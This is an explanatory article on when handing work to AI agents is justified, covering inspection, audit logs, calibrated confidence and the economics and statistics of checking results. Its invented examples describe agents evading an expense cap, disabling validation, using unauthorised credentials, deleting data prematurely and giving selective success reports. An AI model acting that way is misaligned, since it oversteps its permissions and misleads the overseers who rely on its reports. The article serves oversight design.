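# When is it reasonable to hand research or operations work to an AI agent? Inspection, audit and calibrated uncertainty as grounds for trust

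## What is being trusted when work is handed to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a database or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Organisations give agents research work, which produces findings, and operations work, which changes systems in use. In both cases the agent takes many steps that nobody follows as they happen. The person who set the task receives a result and a description of it, and must decide whether to use the result. Current writing on that decision borrows much of its vocabulary from two older fields, which study trust between colleagues and trust in machines such as autopilots.

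### How an agent works through a task

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. A run is one attempt at a task, and it begins with an instruction. The agent drafts a plan and makes a tool call, which is a request, such as a search query or database command, that ordinary software carries out. The agent adjusts its plan after seeing the result, and repeats this cycle until the task is done or it stops to ask something. It then writes a work report telling a person what it did and found. The trace is the full record of the run. It contains the tool calls, their results and any remaining written reasoning, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

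Anthropic gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. Suppose the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the expense policy, so it may ask whether to fetch it from a shared drive before trying again, a step the instruction did not mention. An agent could also get the charge through by splitting it into two smaller ones. In either case, it might report that all receipts were submitted.

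Anthropic describes an agent as having four components: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach). A good opinion of the model alone is therefore weak grounds for trusting the agent. Relying on the same model is different when it has permission to delete files, or when it runs inside a company network instead of on a personal phone.

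A chatbot answers a question with text, and the user decides what to do with it. Delegation means handing over a task so that the agent chooses and carries out the steps, while a person or organisation stays responsible for the result. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines delegation more broadly. It contrasts delegation with consultation and counts any transfer of decision authority as delegation, including letting an AI's answer stand without revision, so a chatbot's user can delegate too. With an agent, though, some decisions take effect before the user has anything to read. As *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out, the user then has to judge whether the agent should have taken the action at all, as well as whether the output is correct.

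Handing work to an AI agent does not automatically transfer responsibility for it. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), treats delegation as an organisational relation much older than software. People delegate because they lack the time or expertise to manage everything themselves, and they give up some direct control in return. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), hold that delegation requires someone to assign authority and responsibility as well as divide a job into parts.

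### Two invented tasks

A regional health authority wants to know whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. An analyst gives an agent three years of clinic records and asks for an estimate of the effect and a review of the published studies. Some hours later, the agent concludes in its work report that reminders cut missed appointments by 18%, in line with eleven earlier studies.

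Several things could have gone wrong without showing in that report. The agent may have dropped every patient with no mobile number on file, so that the 18% describes only patients who can receive a text message. It may have tried six statistical models and kept the one with the largest effect, or joined two tables in a way that counts some appointments twice. In the review, one of the eleven studies may not exist, and another may have found no effect. The agent may also have reported a search that failed with an error as one that found nothing. These errors do harm only when somebody acts on the figure, by publishing it or by paying for reminders in every clinic.

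In the second task, an online retailer is moving its customer database to a new system while the shop stays open. An engineer gives an agent access to both systems and asks it to copy two million customer records, switch the shop over, and delete the old database. In a short work report, the agent states that it copied all the records, the row counts match, and there were no errors.

The counts can match even when the contents are wrong. Accented letters in names may have turned into gibberish, and a time-zone conversion may have moved birthdays by a day. Changes that customers made during the copying may be missing. A blank in the marketing-consent field may have become a "yes", which would send the next newsletter to people who never agreed to receive it. The agent may have switched off a validation rule that kept rejecting records, or used an administrator password it found in a configuration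 file. It may have deleted the old database before anyone tested the backup. Here the harm can start during the run, and the retailer cannot undo all of it. For example, it cannot recall a newsletter it has already sent.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trusting the agent" can refer to trust, reliance or trustworthiness. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. This willingness carries no risk until someone acts on it, as when a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated systems, draws the same distinction, treating trust as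 an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. In the engineer's case, trust is a good opinion of the agent, and reliance is letting the switch-over go ahead unexamined. The agent's trustworthiness depends on whether it really does move records correctly and within its permissions, regardless of what the engineer thinks.

How much people rely on an agent often doesn't match how much they trust it. Lee and See list other influences on reliance, including workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation, and people's confidence in their own ability to do the job. The engineer may distrust the agent and still let it proceed because the licence for the old system expires on Friday. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) also notes evidence that reported trust and actual reliance can diverge. Heavy use of an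 agent is therefore weak evidence that its users trust it, and even weaker evidence that their trust would be justified.

People can rely on sound work for the wrong reason. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a research tradition in which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An engineer who would have approved any migration lacks warranted trust, even if the one they approved was good. Experimenters can miss the difference between reliance and warranted trust because they often measure both trust and reliance by how often people follow the system's advice.

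Lee and See plot a person's trust in a system against the system's capability. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, which leads people to use a system where it fails, and points below it represent distrust, which leads them to reject a system that would have helped. Overtrust might put a wrong figure in a published paper, while distrust might result in a week of unnecessary manual work. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

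A single level of trust in an agent will usually be too high or too low for some of its functions. Lee and See call trust specific when it depends on the capabilities of particular functions, and they report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar, independent ones. Mayer and colleagues make the point by asking, "trust them to do what?" An agent may write sound statistical code but search the literature badly. Nothing in the clinic report shows which parts depend on which skill, because all of it is written in the same fluent prose.

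Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to ability, integrity (adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence. Ability and integrity apply fairly well to agents, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent that copies every record perfectly with an administrator password nobody gave it has shown ability but failed on integrity. Benevolence is harder to apply. Their 1995 definition of trust is meant for a party perceived as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See, writing about machines without intentions, instead use performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for).

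It is unclear whether an agent has intentions, as a colleague does, or lacks them, as the weather does. That question can stay open here, because Lee and See's three headings of performance, process and purpose already call for different evidence. Past results are evidence of performance, and a view of the steps is evidence of process. Purpose depends on what the developer trained the model to do, and it can go wrong without any ill will. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but warn that an imperfectly specified objective can still lead a system to score well on the stated measure and miss the real goal. For example, an agent could finish a data migration with matching row counts but damaged records.

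Fluent language creates a problem that autopilots did not pose. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a system can convey confidence and warmth whether or not it has demonstrated competence, and that it can change a person's decision by disclosing only some facts, even if all of them are true. A report that "row counts match," for example, can be true and still be selective.

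### What a person can see, reconstruct and learn from the agent

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) gives an example from programming, where two people's edits to the same file can conflict and someone has to choose between them. An agent reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." The same sentence could be a true account or a gloss that serves to prevent further questions. A supervisor could tell which by checking the changed files and testing the reason for the choice, for instance that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. A supervisor who only approves or rejects such reports can do so without understanding any of them. Three properties of an agent and its surroundings give the supervisor more to base a decision on.

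Inspectability is how far a person can see, step by step, what an agent is doing or did. It is especially valuable because it can expose a mistake while there is still time to intervene. An engineer watching the migration could notice the validation rule going off and halt the run. An analyst who reads the code alongside the agent's explanation can find the line that removes patients without mobile numbers and ask why it is there. According to Mateescu, users need to know which actions the agent took, under whose authority and why, but they do not need to understand the model's internal architecture. However, inspection only helps if someone looks, and a display that vanishes when the run ends cannot help an investigator a month later.

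Auditability is the extent to which someone other than the agent can later establish what happened, using records the agent could not alter. A companion text on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats auditability and legibility as separate principles. Auditability there concerns whether authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. Legibility, which is close to inspectability, addresses reasoning that users and operators cannot follow.

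A log can be too incomplete to audit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. In the migration, such a log would show that the agent wrote to the customer table at 02:14, but not what it wrote. In another of the paper's examples, the log records an e-mail that an agent sent but omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked, the rewording, and the human approval that followed. An auditor then cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule or evaded it. With fuller records, an audit can uncover what happened when nobody was watching, and can contradict the work report. However, it comes too late to prevent the harm, and it does not establish whether a recorded choice was sensible.

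Calibrated reporting concerns the agent's own statements of confidence. (Researchers also speak of "calibrated trust", by which they mean the match between a person's trust and a system's capability.) An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its actual success, so that work it reports at 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. In symbols, for every level of confidence c that the agent states,

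P(success | stated confidence = c) = c.

Asking an agent to report its confidence can reveal doubts that don't show in its actions. For example, the agent may have to guess whether a blank consent field meant "no" or "never asked". Even a perfect log would record only the conversion, not how uncertain the guess was. If the agent also reports 60% confidence in that one field, the engineer knows to check it first.

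Nobody can verify a stated confidence from a single run, because one failure at 80% doesn't show that the figure was wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the failures. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no rigorous, standardised way to compare how reliably agents report uncertainty. Lumbroso recommends a simpler convention, in which every completion report names what the agent did not verify. "I compared row counts but not the contents of the fields" would have helped the retailer more than any percentage, though someone would still have to check that the list of omissions was complete.

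### How much is enough for a given task

Mayer and colleagues propose that people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive, and go ahead when the trust is greater. That describes how people behave, but whether they ought to go ahead depends on the evidence available to them. We can call the minimum required the transparency threshold, meaning the least that must be visible, checkable and honestly reported to justify delegating a given task. This is a working definition, not an established standard, and it doesn't specify a number. It is also open to dispute, since some would let a long record of good results replace much of the visibility.

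The threshold has to vary with the task. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) argues that the scenario and the agent's configuration determine which desirable properties should take priority. Three of the task features that Tomašev and colleagues set out matter most here. Criticality is how severe the consequences would be if the work failed. Verifiability is how easily someone can validate the outcome, which is much easier for a formal mathematical proof than for open-ended research. Reversibility is how far people can undo the effects, which is possible with a drafted e-mail but not a sent one.

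The two invented tasks differ on the last two features. No one at the health authority knows the true effect of reminders, so the analyst has no known answer to compare with the 18%. The evidence has to come from the method: the code, the list of excluded patients, the models the agent tried and discarded, the searches it ran and the text of the studies it cites. The analyst can check these after the run, as long as nobody has yet acted on the result. How many are worth checking depends on the time and effort required.

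For the migration, the engineer can check much of the result by comparing the old and new databases field by field. Timing is harder, because the comparison has to happen before the switch-over, and certainly before the deletion. The log also has to be kept where the agent cannot edit it. Copying records into a test system requires little advance assurance, because the engineer can throw the copy away, but deleting the original requires a great deal. Without that assurance, the engineer can still delegate the copying and withhold permission to delete. Mayer and colleagues note that people can cooperate without trust when controls remove the vulnerability, so the engineer does not have to trust the agent not to delete the old database if it is unable to do so.

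## When is a task worth handing over, given the cost of checking it?

Delegation saves the time a person would have spent on a task, but checking the result uses some of it up again. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put figures on both for 220 office tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its version in about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred it to an expert's own work 39% of the time. Suppose an expert reviews every version and redoes the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases. The average time is then

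4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. Newer models produce usable work more often, which shrinks the last term, but even a perfect model leaves the review to do. On these figures, as Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out, the work can't go more than about 3.6 times faster unless reviewing itself speeds up.

This calculation assumes that the expert always reviews the work and catches every bad result. In practice, people decide how much to check, and the person deciding often doesn't bear the consequences of a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that decision mathematically.

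### The model step by step

A worker has one task and chooses how likely they are to delegate it to an AI and how much effort, *s*, from 0 to 1, to spend checking the result. The worker succeeds by hand with probability *h*, at a cost *C* in time and effort. The AI succeeds with probability *a*, at a cost which is zero by default.

Delegated work can succeed in two ways. Either the AI gets it right, or it gets it wrong and the worker notices, redoes the task and succeeds. The chance of noticing an error is φ(*s*). It is zero without any checking and rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before, because the obvious mistakes turn up early. A worker who finds an error pays the full cost *C* to redo the task, and succeeds with the usual probability *h*. For a delegated task, then,

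success = *a* + (1 − *a*) × φ(*s*) × *h*

cost = *s* + (1 − *a*) × φ(*s*) × *C*.

The worker's payoff is their benefit from success times its probability, minus their loss from failure times its probability, minus their cost. The institution's payoff has the same form, but its benefit and loss are usually larger, and it bears only part of the worker's cost, for example through pay. The worker picks the option with the highest payoff of their own. The institution sees the outcome but does not control how the worker reached it.

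### A worked example

In the paper's default numbers, the AI succeeds with probability 0.65 and the worker with probability 0.75. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and counts 0.3 of the worker's cost. The units are arbitrary. Take a worker whose own effort on the task costs 3. Working by hand gives

worker: 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 3 = 1.5

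institution: 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.6.

If the worker delegates and checks nothing, the cost disappears and the success rate falls to 0.65:

worker: 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1

institution: 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9.

The worker in this example ends up 1.6 units better off and the institution 1.7 worse off, although the worker is neither careless nor misinformed about the AI. The worker saves 3 units of effort but loses 1.4 from a ten-point higher risk of failure. The institution loses 2.6 from the same increase in risk and gains only 0.9 as its share of the saved effort.

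For checked delegation we need a formula for detection. The default is φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where the detection parameter α sets how much a given effort reveals. Let α be 1. Catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 3 = 7.5 to the worker, because it gives a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, minus the cost of redoing the task. Errors occur 35% of the time, so the worker chooses *s* to maximise

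0.35 × 7.5 × φ(*s*) − *s* = 2.625 × φ(*s*) − *s*.

At the best level of effort, the benefit of a little more checking equals its cost. That gives 2.625 × 2/(1 + 2*s*)² = 1, so (1 + 2*s*)² = 5.25 and *s* ≈ 0.646. The worker then catches about 56% of the AI's errors. The success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.564 × 0.75 ≈ 0.798, and the cost is 0.646 + 0.35 × 0.564 × 3 ≈ 1.24.

| Way of working | Success rate | Worker's cost | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
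|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 6.60 |
| Delegated, unchecked | 0.65 | 0.00 | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegated, checked | 0.80 | 1.24 | 3.93 | 8.38 |

Checked delegation leaves the institution about 1.8 better off than manual work, and it is also the worker's best option. It succeeds more often than the worker or the AI alone, because some tasks get a second attempt.

The worker still checks less than the institution would like. At full effort (*s* = 1), the institution's gain over manual work would be 2.34 instead of 1.78, while the worker would lose only 0.08. Huang and colleagues therefore consider paying workers for checking. A payment of 0.2 per unit of effort raises this worker's effort from 0.65 to 0.78 and the institution's gain to 1.88 after subtracting the payment. The scheme works only if the institution can see how much the worker checked, so it needs a record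 of the person's work as well as the agent's.

### Why small differences change behaviour abruptly

For any given checking effort, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the probability of delegating, so the worker does best to delegate every time if delegating is even slightly better than working by hand, and never if it is slightly worse. Without checking, the worker in the example gains *C* − 1.4 by delegating, so someone whose own effort costs 1.5 always delegates and someone whose effort costs 1.3 never does. Workers whose effort costs close to 1.4 are nearly indifferent, but the institution loses about 2.2 whenever one of them switches.

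Better checking can also lead a worker to switch from doing the work to delegating it, which can leave the institution worse off. A worker with an effort cost of 1, for example, works by hand while α is below about 0.35. Just above that level, they delegate everything and put a lot of effort (0.75) into checking, but catch only 35% of the errors. The institution ends up 0.2 worse off than before and doesn't recover the loss until α reaches about 0.39.

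A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose a worker with the same cost is poor at checking, and the AI's success rate rises from 0.65 to 0.70. The worker now prefers to delegate without checking, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual. The worker whose effort costs 3 begins checking when α passes 0.19, with very little effort at first, but the institution keeps losing until it breaks even at an α of about 0.37, when the worker catches 29% of errors. This change becomes abrupt too if early checking reveals almost nothing, as when an analyst must spend an hour learning how the tables fit together before finding any mistakes.

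Huang and colleagues find that the switch from manual work to delegation is less abrupt if friction grows with the share of work delegated. Workers near the switching point then delegate part of the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar result for an agent that takes many separate actions. If each unreviewed action carries a fixed expected harm, it is best to review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If errors spread into later actions, reviewing only some of them can be best. For example, when expected harm is about a third of the review cost and errors spread fairly strongly, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed.

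Lijo tested an AI model as a reviewer of short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. The model could look up nine source lines. Its instructions set a cost for each lookup and each missed error, which made checking everything worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. In 96% of 120 reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, and it switched from nothing to everything as the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. When Lijo told the model that 3% of drafts were wrong but the true figure was 30%, it skipped most of the checks and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. This was one model following costs written into its prompt, so it is weak evidence about people. But it shows how much the decision to check depends on the assumed error rate, which an organisation has to estimate from results it has already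 checked.

### Which tasks are easier to hand over

In the example, unchecked delegation pays the institution when its share of the saved effort is larger than its expected loss:

0.3 × *C* > 26 × (0.75 − *a*).

For a worker whose effort costs 3, this holds once the AI's success rate passes about 0.715. So an agent nearly as reliable as the person it replaces can go unchecked, at least on these numbers. Several properties of a task shift that threshold or change the value of a check. Tomašev and colleagues' definitions of verifiability, reversibility and criticality fit into the model fairly directly.

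Higher stakes raise the institution's benefit and loss. If its loss from failure doubles from 12 to 24, it loses 2.9 instead of 1.7 by delegating without checking, and it needs an α of about 0.41 to break even on checked delegation. The worker behaves the same way, because their own payoffs haven't changed. An institution that hands out riskier tasks can't expect people to check more carefully unless it requires them to or gives them a reason.

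Catching an error after a step has run is less useful if the step can't be undone. In the model, a worker who finds a mistake can always start again, but the engineer can't do that once the agent has deleted the old database. For an irreversible step, only checks made beforehand should therefore count towards φ(*s*). Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction for failures found during a run. The system can reassign a reversible step automatically, but the run should stop or pass to a person if the step is irreversible and critical.

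Verifiability corresponds to α, and the person delegating can sometimes improve it by splitting up the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until every part has a check that someone can carry out, and delegating only then. The database migration splits well into copying, comparing, switching over and deleting, and software can do the comparing. The clinic study splits less well, because a script can count the patients the agent left out, but deciding whether it was sensible to leave them out takes judgement.

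Dividing, specifying and monitoring work takes effort. Short, predictable, low-stakes tasks may not be worth that effort, and Tomašev and colleagues would skip the formal steps for them. They also note that a critical task may need so much monitoring that it is cheaper to delegate it to a human.

A specific request makes the agent more likely to succeed. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened their tasks to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A vague request also makes errors harder to recognise. If the analyst never said whether a cancelled appointment counts as missed, it is hard to tell whether an estimate of 18% is wrong. But writing a specific request takes time, which the default model doesn't include. In the worked example, the worker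 no longer benefits from unchecked delegation once the cost of instructing the agent exceeds 1.6.

Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, reaches much the same list from experience of management and outsourcing. He would delegate tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks, and keep back important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess. In the model, such work has α close to zero, so effort spent on checking it achieves almost nothing. Delegating it makes sense only if the agent is reliable enough to go unchecked, and an organisation that can't assess the work can't establish that for itself.

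### Transparency as cheaper checking

Huang and colleagues treat α as an ability of the worker. The same worker will find more errors in an hour, though, if the agent's work is laid out for inspection. If the agent in the clinic study hands over its code, exclusions and sources, the analyst can look for mistakes without reconstructing the whole analysis. Transparency of this kind has the same effect in the model as a higher α. For the worker whose own effort costs 3, the formulas give:

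| Detection parameter α | Checking effort chosen | Share of errors caught | Institution's change from manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0% | −1.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 20% | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 38% | +0.61 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 56% | +1.78 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 69% | +2.63 |

The agent and the worker's incentives are the same in these rows, so easier detection alone turns the institution's loss into a gain. In the last row, the worker spends less effort than in the row above and still catches more.

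An agent's disclosures are useful only if they help a person find more errors for the same effort. A trace of forty thousand lines may leave α unchanged because it takes so much effort to read, while a short list of changed records could raise it. As in the example of the worker with the cost of 1, a small improvement can persuade someone to delegate before their checks are good enough to protect the institution.

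Lijo expresses a similar argument in minutes. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is present, *R* the time to repair it, and *c* the time it costs later if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above

*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*).

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. When the agent's error rate is above this threshold, however far above, a well-informed person keeps checking until the chance that an undetected error remains falls to 0.85%. A more accurate agent therefore saves checking time, but the finished work is no more accurate until the agent's own error rate falls below the threshold. If better records halve the time it takes to find an error, the chance that an undetected error remains also halves, to about 0.42%. This is a good argument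 for spending money on transparency as well as accuracy, but Lijo has not tested the prediction, and the exact result depends on a particular formula for how detection improves with time.

### Where the model could mislead

The most doubtful assumption is that a worker who redoes the task is as likely to succeed as usual, whatever made the AI fail. Often both will fail for the same reason. If two clinic tables contain duplicate appointments, the analyst may make the same mistake as the agent when joining them. Suppose that in the worked example the worker succeeds only half the time on tasks the AI got wrong, and knows this. They then check less, because catching an error is worth less to them. The institution's gain of 1.78 becomes a loss of about 0.1.

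The model also assumes that a worker never rejects correct work. If workers did, unnecessary repairs would add to the cost of checking, and replacing a correct result with a wrong one would lower the success rate.

Huang and colleagues describe their default numbers as illustrative, chosen to make the thresholds visible. They also show how to estimate the parameters from real data, using one radiologist's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The radiologist alone matched the experts on 44.7% of cases, the AI on 36.8%, and the radiologist with the AI on 39.5%. From this they infer that the radiologist caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, and they had already removed cases in which the radiologist overrode a correct AI reading. The example demonstrates the method but provides little evidence of how well radiologists check. Experiments are needed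 to measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes in practice.

The model is also static. It covers one worker and one task, with fixed abilities. Over months of delegating, people may get better at spotting an agent's typical mistakes or lose the skill they need to redo the work, and either change would move the thresholds.

When many tasks need checking, the checks compete for the same people's time. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who re-checks a reliable module and so has less time for a fragile one. A check that is worthwhile on its own can therefore still be a poor use of an expert's time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects this shortage to get worse, because computing power keeps making automation cheaper while scarce expertise and slow feedback make verification more expensive. It predicts that organisations will deploy more unverified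 work rather than wait for reviewers to catch up.

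## How many checked results justify leaving the rest unchecked?

Suppose an expert has checked 59 of an agent's results and found no errors. If the agent were in fact wrong on 5% of such tasks, the chance of a clean sample that large would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. By convention, 59 clean results therefore support an error rate below 5% "at 95% confidence". For an error rate *p* and *n* independent tasks, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the smallest adequate sample satisfies

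(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Error rate to support | Results needed with no errors | Results needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

For small error rates the formula gives roughly 3/*p* checks, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many. An agent whose error rate is above the limit would rarely produce such a sample. This doesn't mean the agent has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, which would also depend on how plausible that was beforehand.

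A sample supports claims only about the population it came from. In the database migration, the engineer could pick 2,995 customer records at random and compare the old and new versions. If they all match, probably fewer than 0.1% of the records are damaged, but that could still be nearly 2,000 of the two million. To predict how the agent will handle the next migration, the engineer would need a sample of migrations rather than records, and few retailers will ever run 59 migrations.

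Small errors also add up within a run. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, then a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For such a run to succeed 95% of the time, the error rate per step has to be about 0.05%. Supporting that rate takes roughly 5,840 clean steps, about as many as in 59 clean runs. Checking single steps may be easier than checking whole runs, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps to check.

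Real agents depart from this calculation because they sometimes correct their own mistakes and their errors cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong answer. This matters most when one agent checks another. If an agent is wrong on 5% of tasks and its checker misses 5% of errors at random, only 0.25% of tasks end in an undetected error. If the checker has the same blind spots as the agent, the figure could be close to 5%.

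### Choosing which results to release

An organisation can release some of an agent's answers without review and hold back the rest. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a statistical method for deciding which to release. It applies to a common arrangement in which one model, the generator, writes an answer, and another, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests improvements. The generator can then try again. A release rule sets a pass mark and a maximum number of rounds. The first answer to reach the pass mark goes out, and if none reaches it, a person takes over the task.

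The organisation first decides what share of released answers may be wrong, such as 5%, and what risk it accepts of choosing a rule that lets more errors through, such as 10%. The method then has four steps.

1. Run the AI on pilot tasks, giving each task one of the possible pass marks at random. Whenever an answer passes, an expert marks it right or wrong. This continues until the experts have marked a planned number of answers. Each judgement counts towards every round limit that would have released the same answer.
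2. For each rule, count the marked answers that it would have released, *R*, and the errors among them, *B*. Then calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5%. With no errors this probability is 0.95ᴿ, as in the calculation for 59 clean results.
3. Correct for the number of rules. Testing many candidates gives each bad one a chance to pass by luck. For example, if an organisation tried ten separate agents that were all wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one would produce 59 clean results is 39%. The correction demands stronger evidence from each rule, so that the chance of approving any bad rule stays below 10%.
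4. Of the approved rules, choose the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If no rule qualifies, send everything to people.

Cho and Sun prove that, in this case, the chosen rule has at least a 90% chance of keeping errors within the tolerance, however poor the verifier's scores are. The proof assumes that the pilot tasks are independent and resemble later ones, that the AI doesn't change, and that the experts' marks are right.

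Cho and Sun tested the method on MultiHiertt, a benchmark of questions about company financial reports. One question is how fast a division's service sales grew in the year when its product sales were highest. They used 7,495 questions for pilots and held back 1,000 for testing. The generator got 53.6% right at the first attempt and 88.65% after ten rounds of feedback. If every final answer had been released, 11.35% would have been wrong, more than twice the 5% tolerance.

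Three pass marks and ten round limits gave 30 possible rules. The comparison rules used no expert marks and released an answer once the verifier had given high scores for several rounds in a row.

| Release rule | Expert evaluations | Tasks released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from expert marks | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Chosen from expert marks | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
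| Chosen from expert marks | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Score of at least 0.90, three rounds in a row | none | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Score of at least 0.95, five rounds in a row | none | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Score of 1.00, three rounds in a row | none | 1.30% | 0.00% |

The first three rows are averages over 30 repetitions, but almost every repetition approved either no rule or the same rule. With 1,000 evaluations, 27 repetitions approved no rule. The other three approved a rule that released any answer with a perfect score within ten rounds, which covered 25% of the test questions. With 5,000 evaluations, 29 of the 30 repetitions chose that same rule. The AI was no better in the later pilots, but the organisation had enough evidence to use it.

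A thousand evaluations were too few because most were of answers that only a more lenient rule would have released. Based on the study's release rates, only about 110 to 130 would have counted towards the chosen rule. After the correction for 30 candidate rules, that rule needed 88 marked answers with no errors, or 128 with one. If it had been the only candidate, 45 answers with no errors would have been enough.

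The rules that relied on the verifier either exceeded the error tolerance or released almost no answers. An error rate of 5.72% is close to acceptable, and some organisations would accept it to automate three-quarters of the work, but they couldn't have known the rate without checking answers. The verifier's scores also don't reliably show whether another attempt helps. On a harder set of 1,676 questions, with a pass mark of 0.90, 13.46% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.68% of those that passed later. With a pass mark of 1.00, however, extra rounds lowered the error rate from 6.25% for one round to 1.48% over all ten.

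Whether 5,000 evaluations are worth the effort depends on how much work follows. In the *GDPval* study of office tasks, reviewing took about 27% as long as doing the work. At that ratio, 5,000 evaluations take as long as about 1,350 tasks, and a rule that releases a quarter of the work recovers that time after about 5,400 more tasks. An organisation with a few hundred tasks a year would do better to keep checking them all.

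### How good are the marks?

To mark the answers in this study, Cho and Sun corrected the benchmark's grading program, compared its verdicts with the original reports using an AI coding tool, and had a researcher settle unclear cases. They also dropped 377 questions whose answers they couldn't determine, which an organisation can't do with its own work. The experiment is good evidence about the statistics, but not about how well experts would do the marking, because no panel of working experts did it here.

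Real reviewers can disagree widely. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by video. Two reviewers scored recordings from the same batches. One found critical failures in 5.0% of interviews and the other in 2.0%, so the choice of reviewer could decide whether the agent met a 3% limit. Yet the reviewer who found fewer critical failures was stricter on overall quality by 0.79 standard deviations, mostly on matters of degree such as how long a pause is too long. The two agreed more closely on events such as frozen video.

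Missed errors are a more serious problem than disagreement, because they make the agent look better than it is. If experts notice only 56% of errors, as the worker did in the earlier example, a true error rate of 5% is measured as 2.8%. The guarantee then covers only the errors that experts notice. Some results, such as the 18% estimate in the clinic study, can't be marked right or wrong in a reasonable time.

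### Why a narrow margin takes so many checks

The number of checks depends heavily on how far the agent's error rate lies below the limit. In a sample of *n* results, the observed error rate typically differs from the true rate *e* by about

√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

To show that the agent meets the limit, this sampling error has to be small compared with the margin Δ, the gap between the limit and the true rate. So *n* has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/Δ², and halving the margin takes about four times as many checks. For a limit of 5%, tested at 95% confidence, the approximate numbers that give a good agent an 80% chance of passing are:

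| True error rate | Margin below the limit | Checked results needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 points | 120 |
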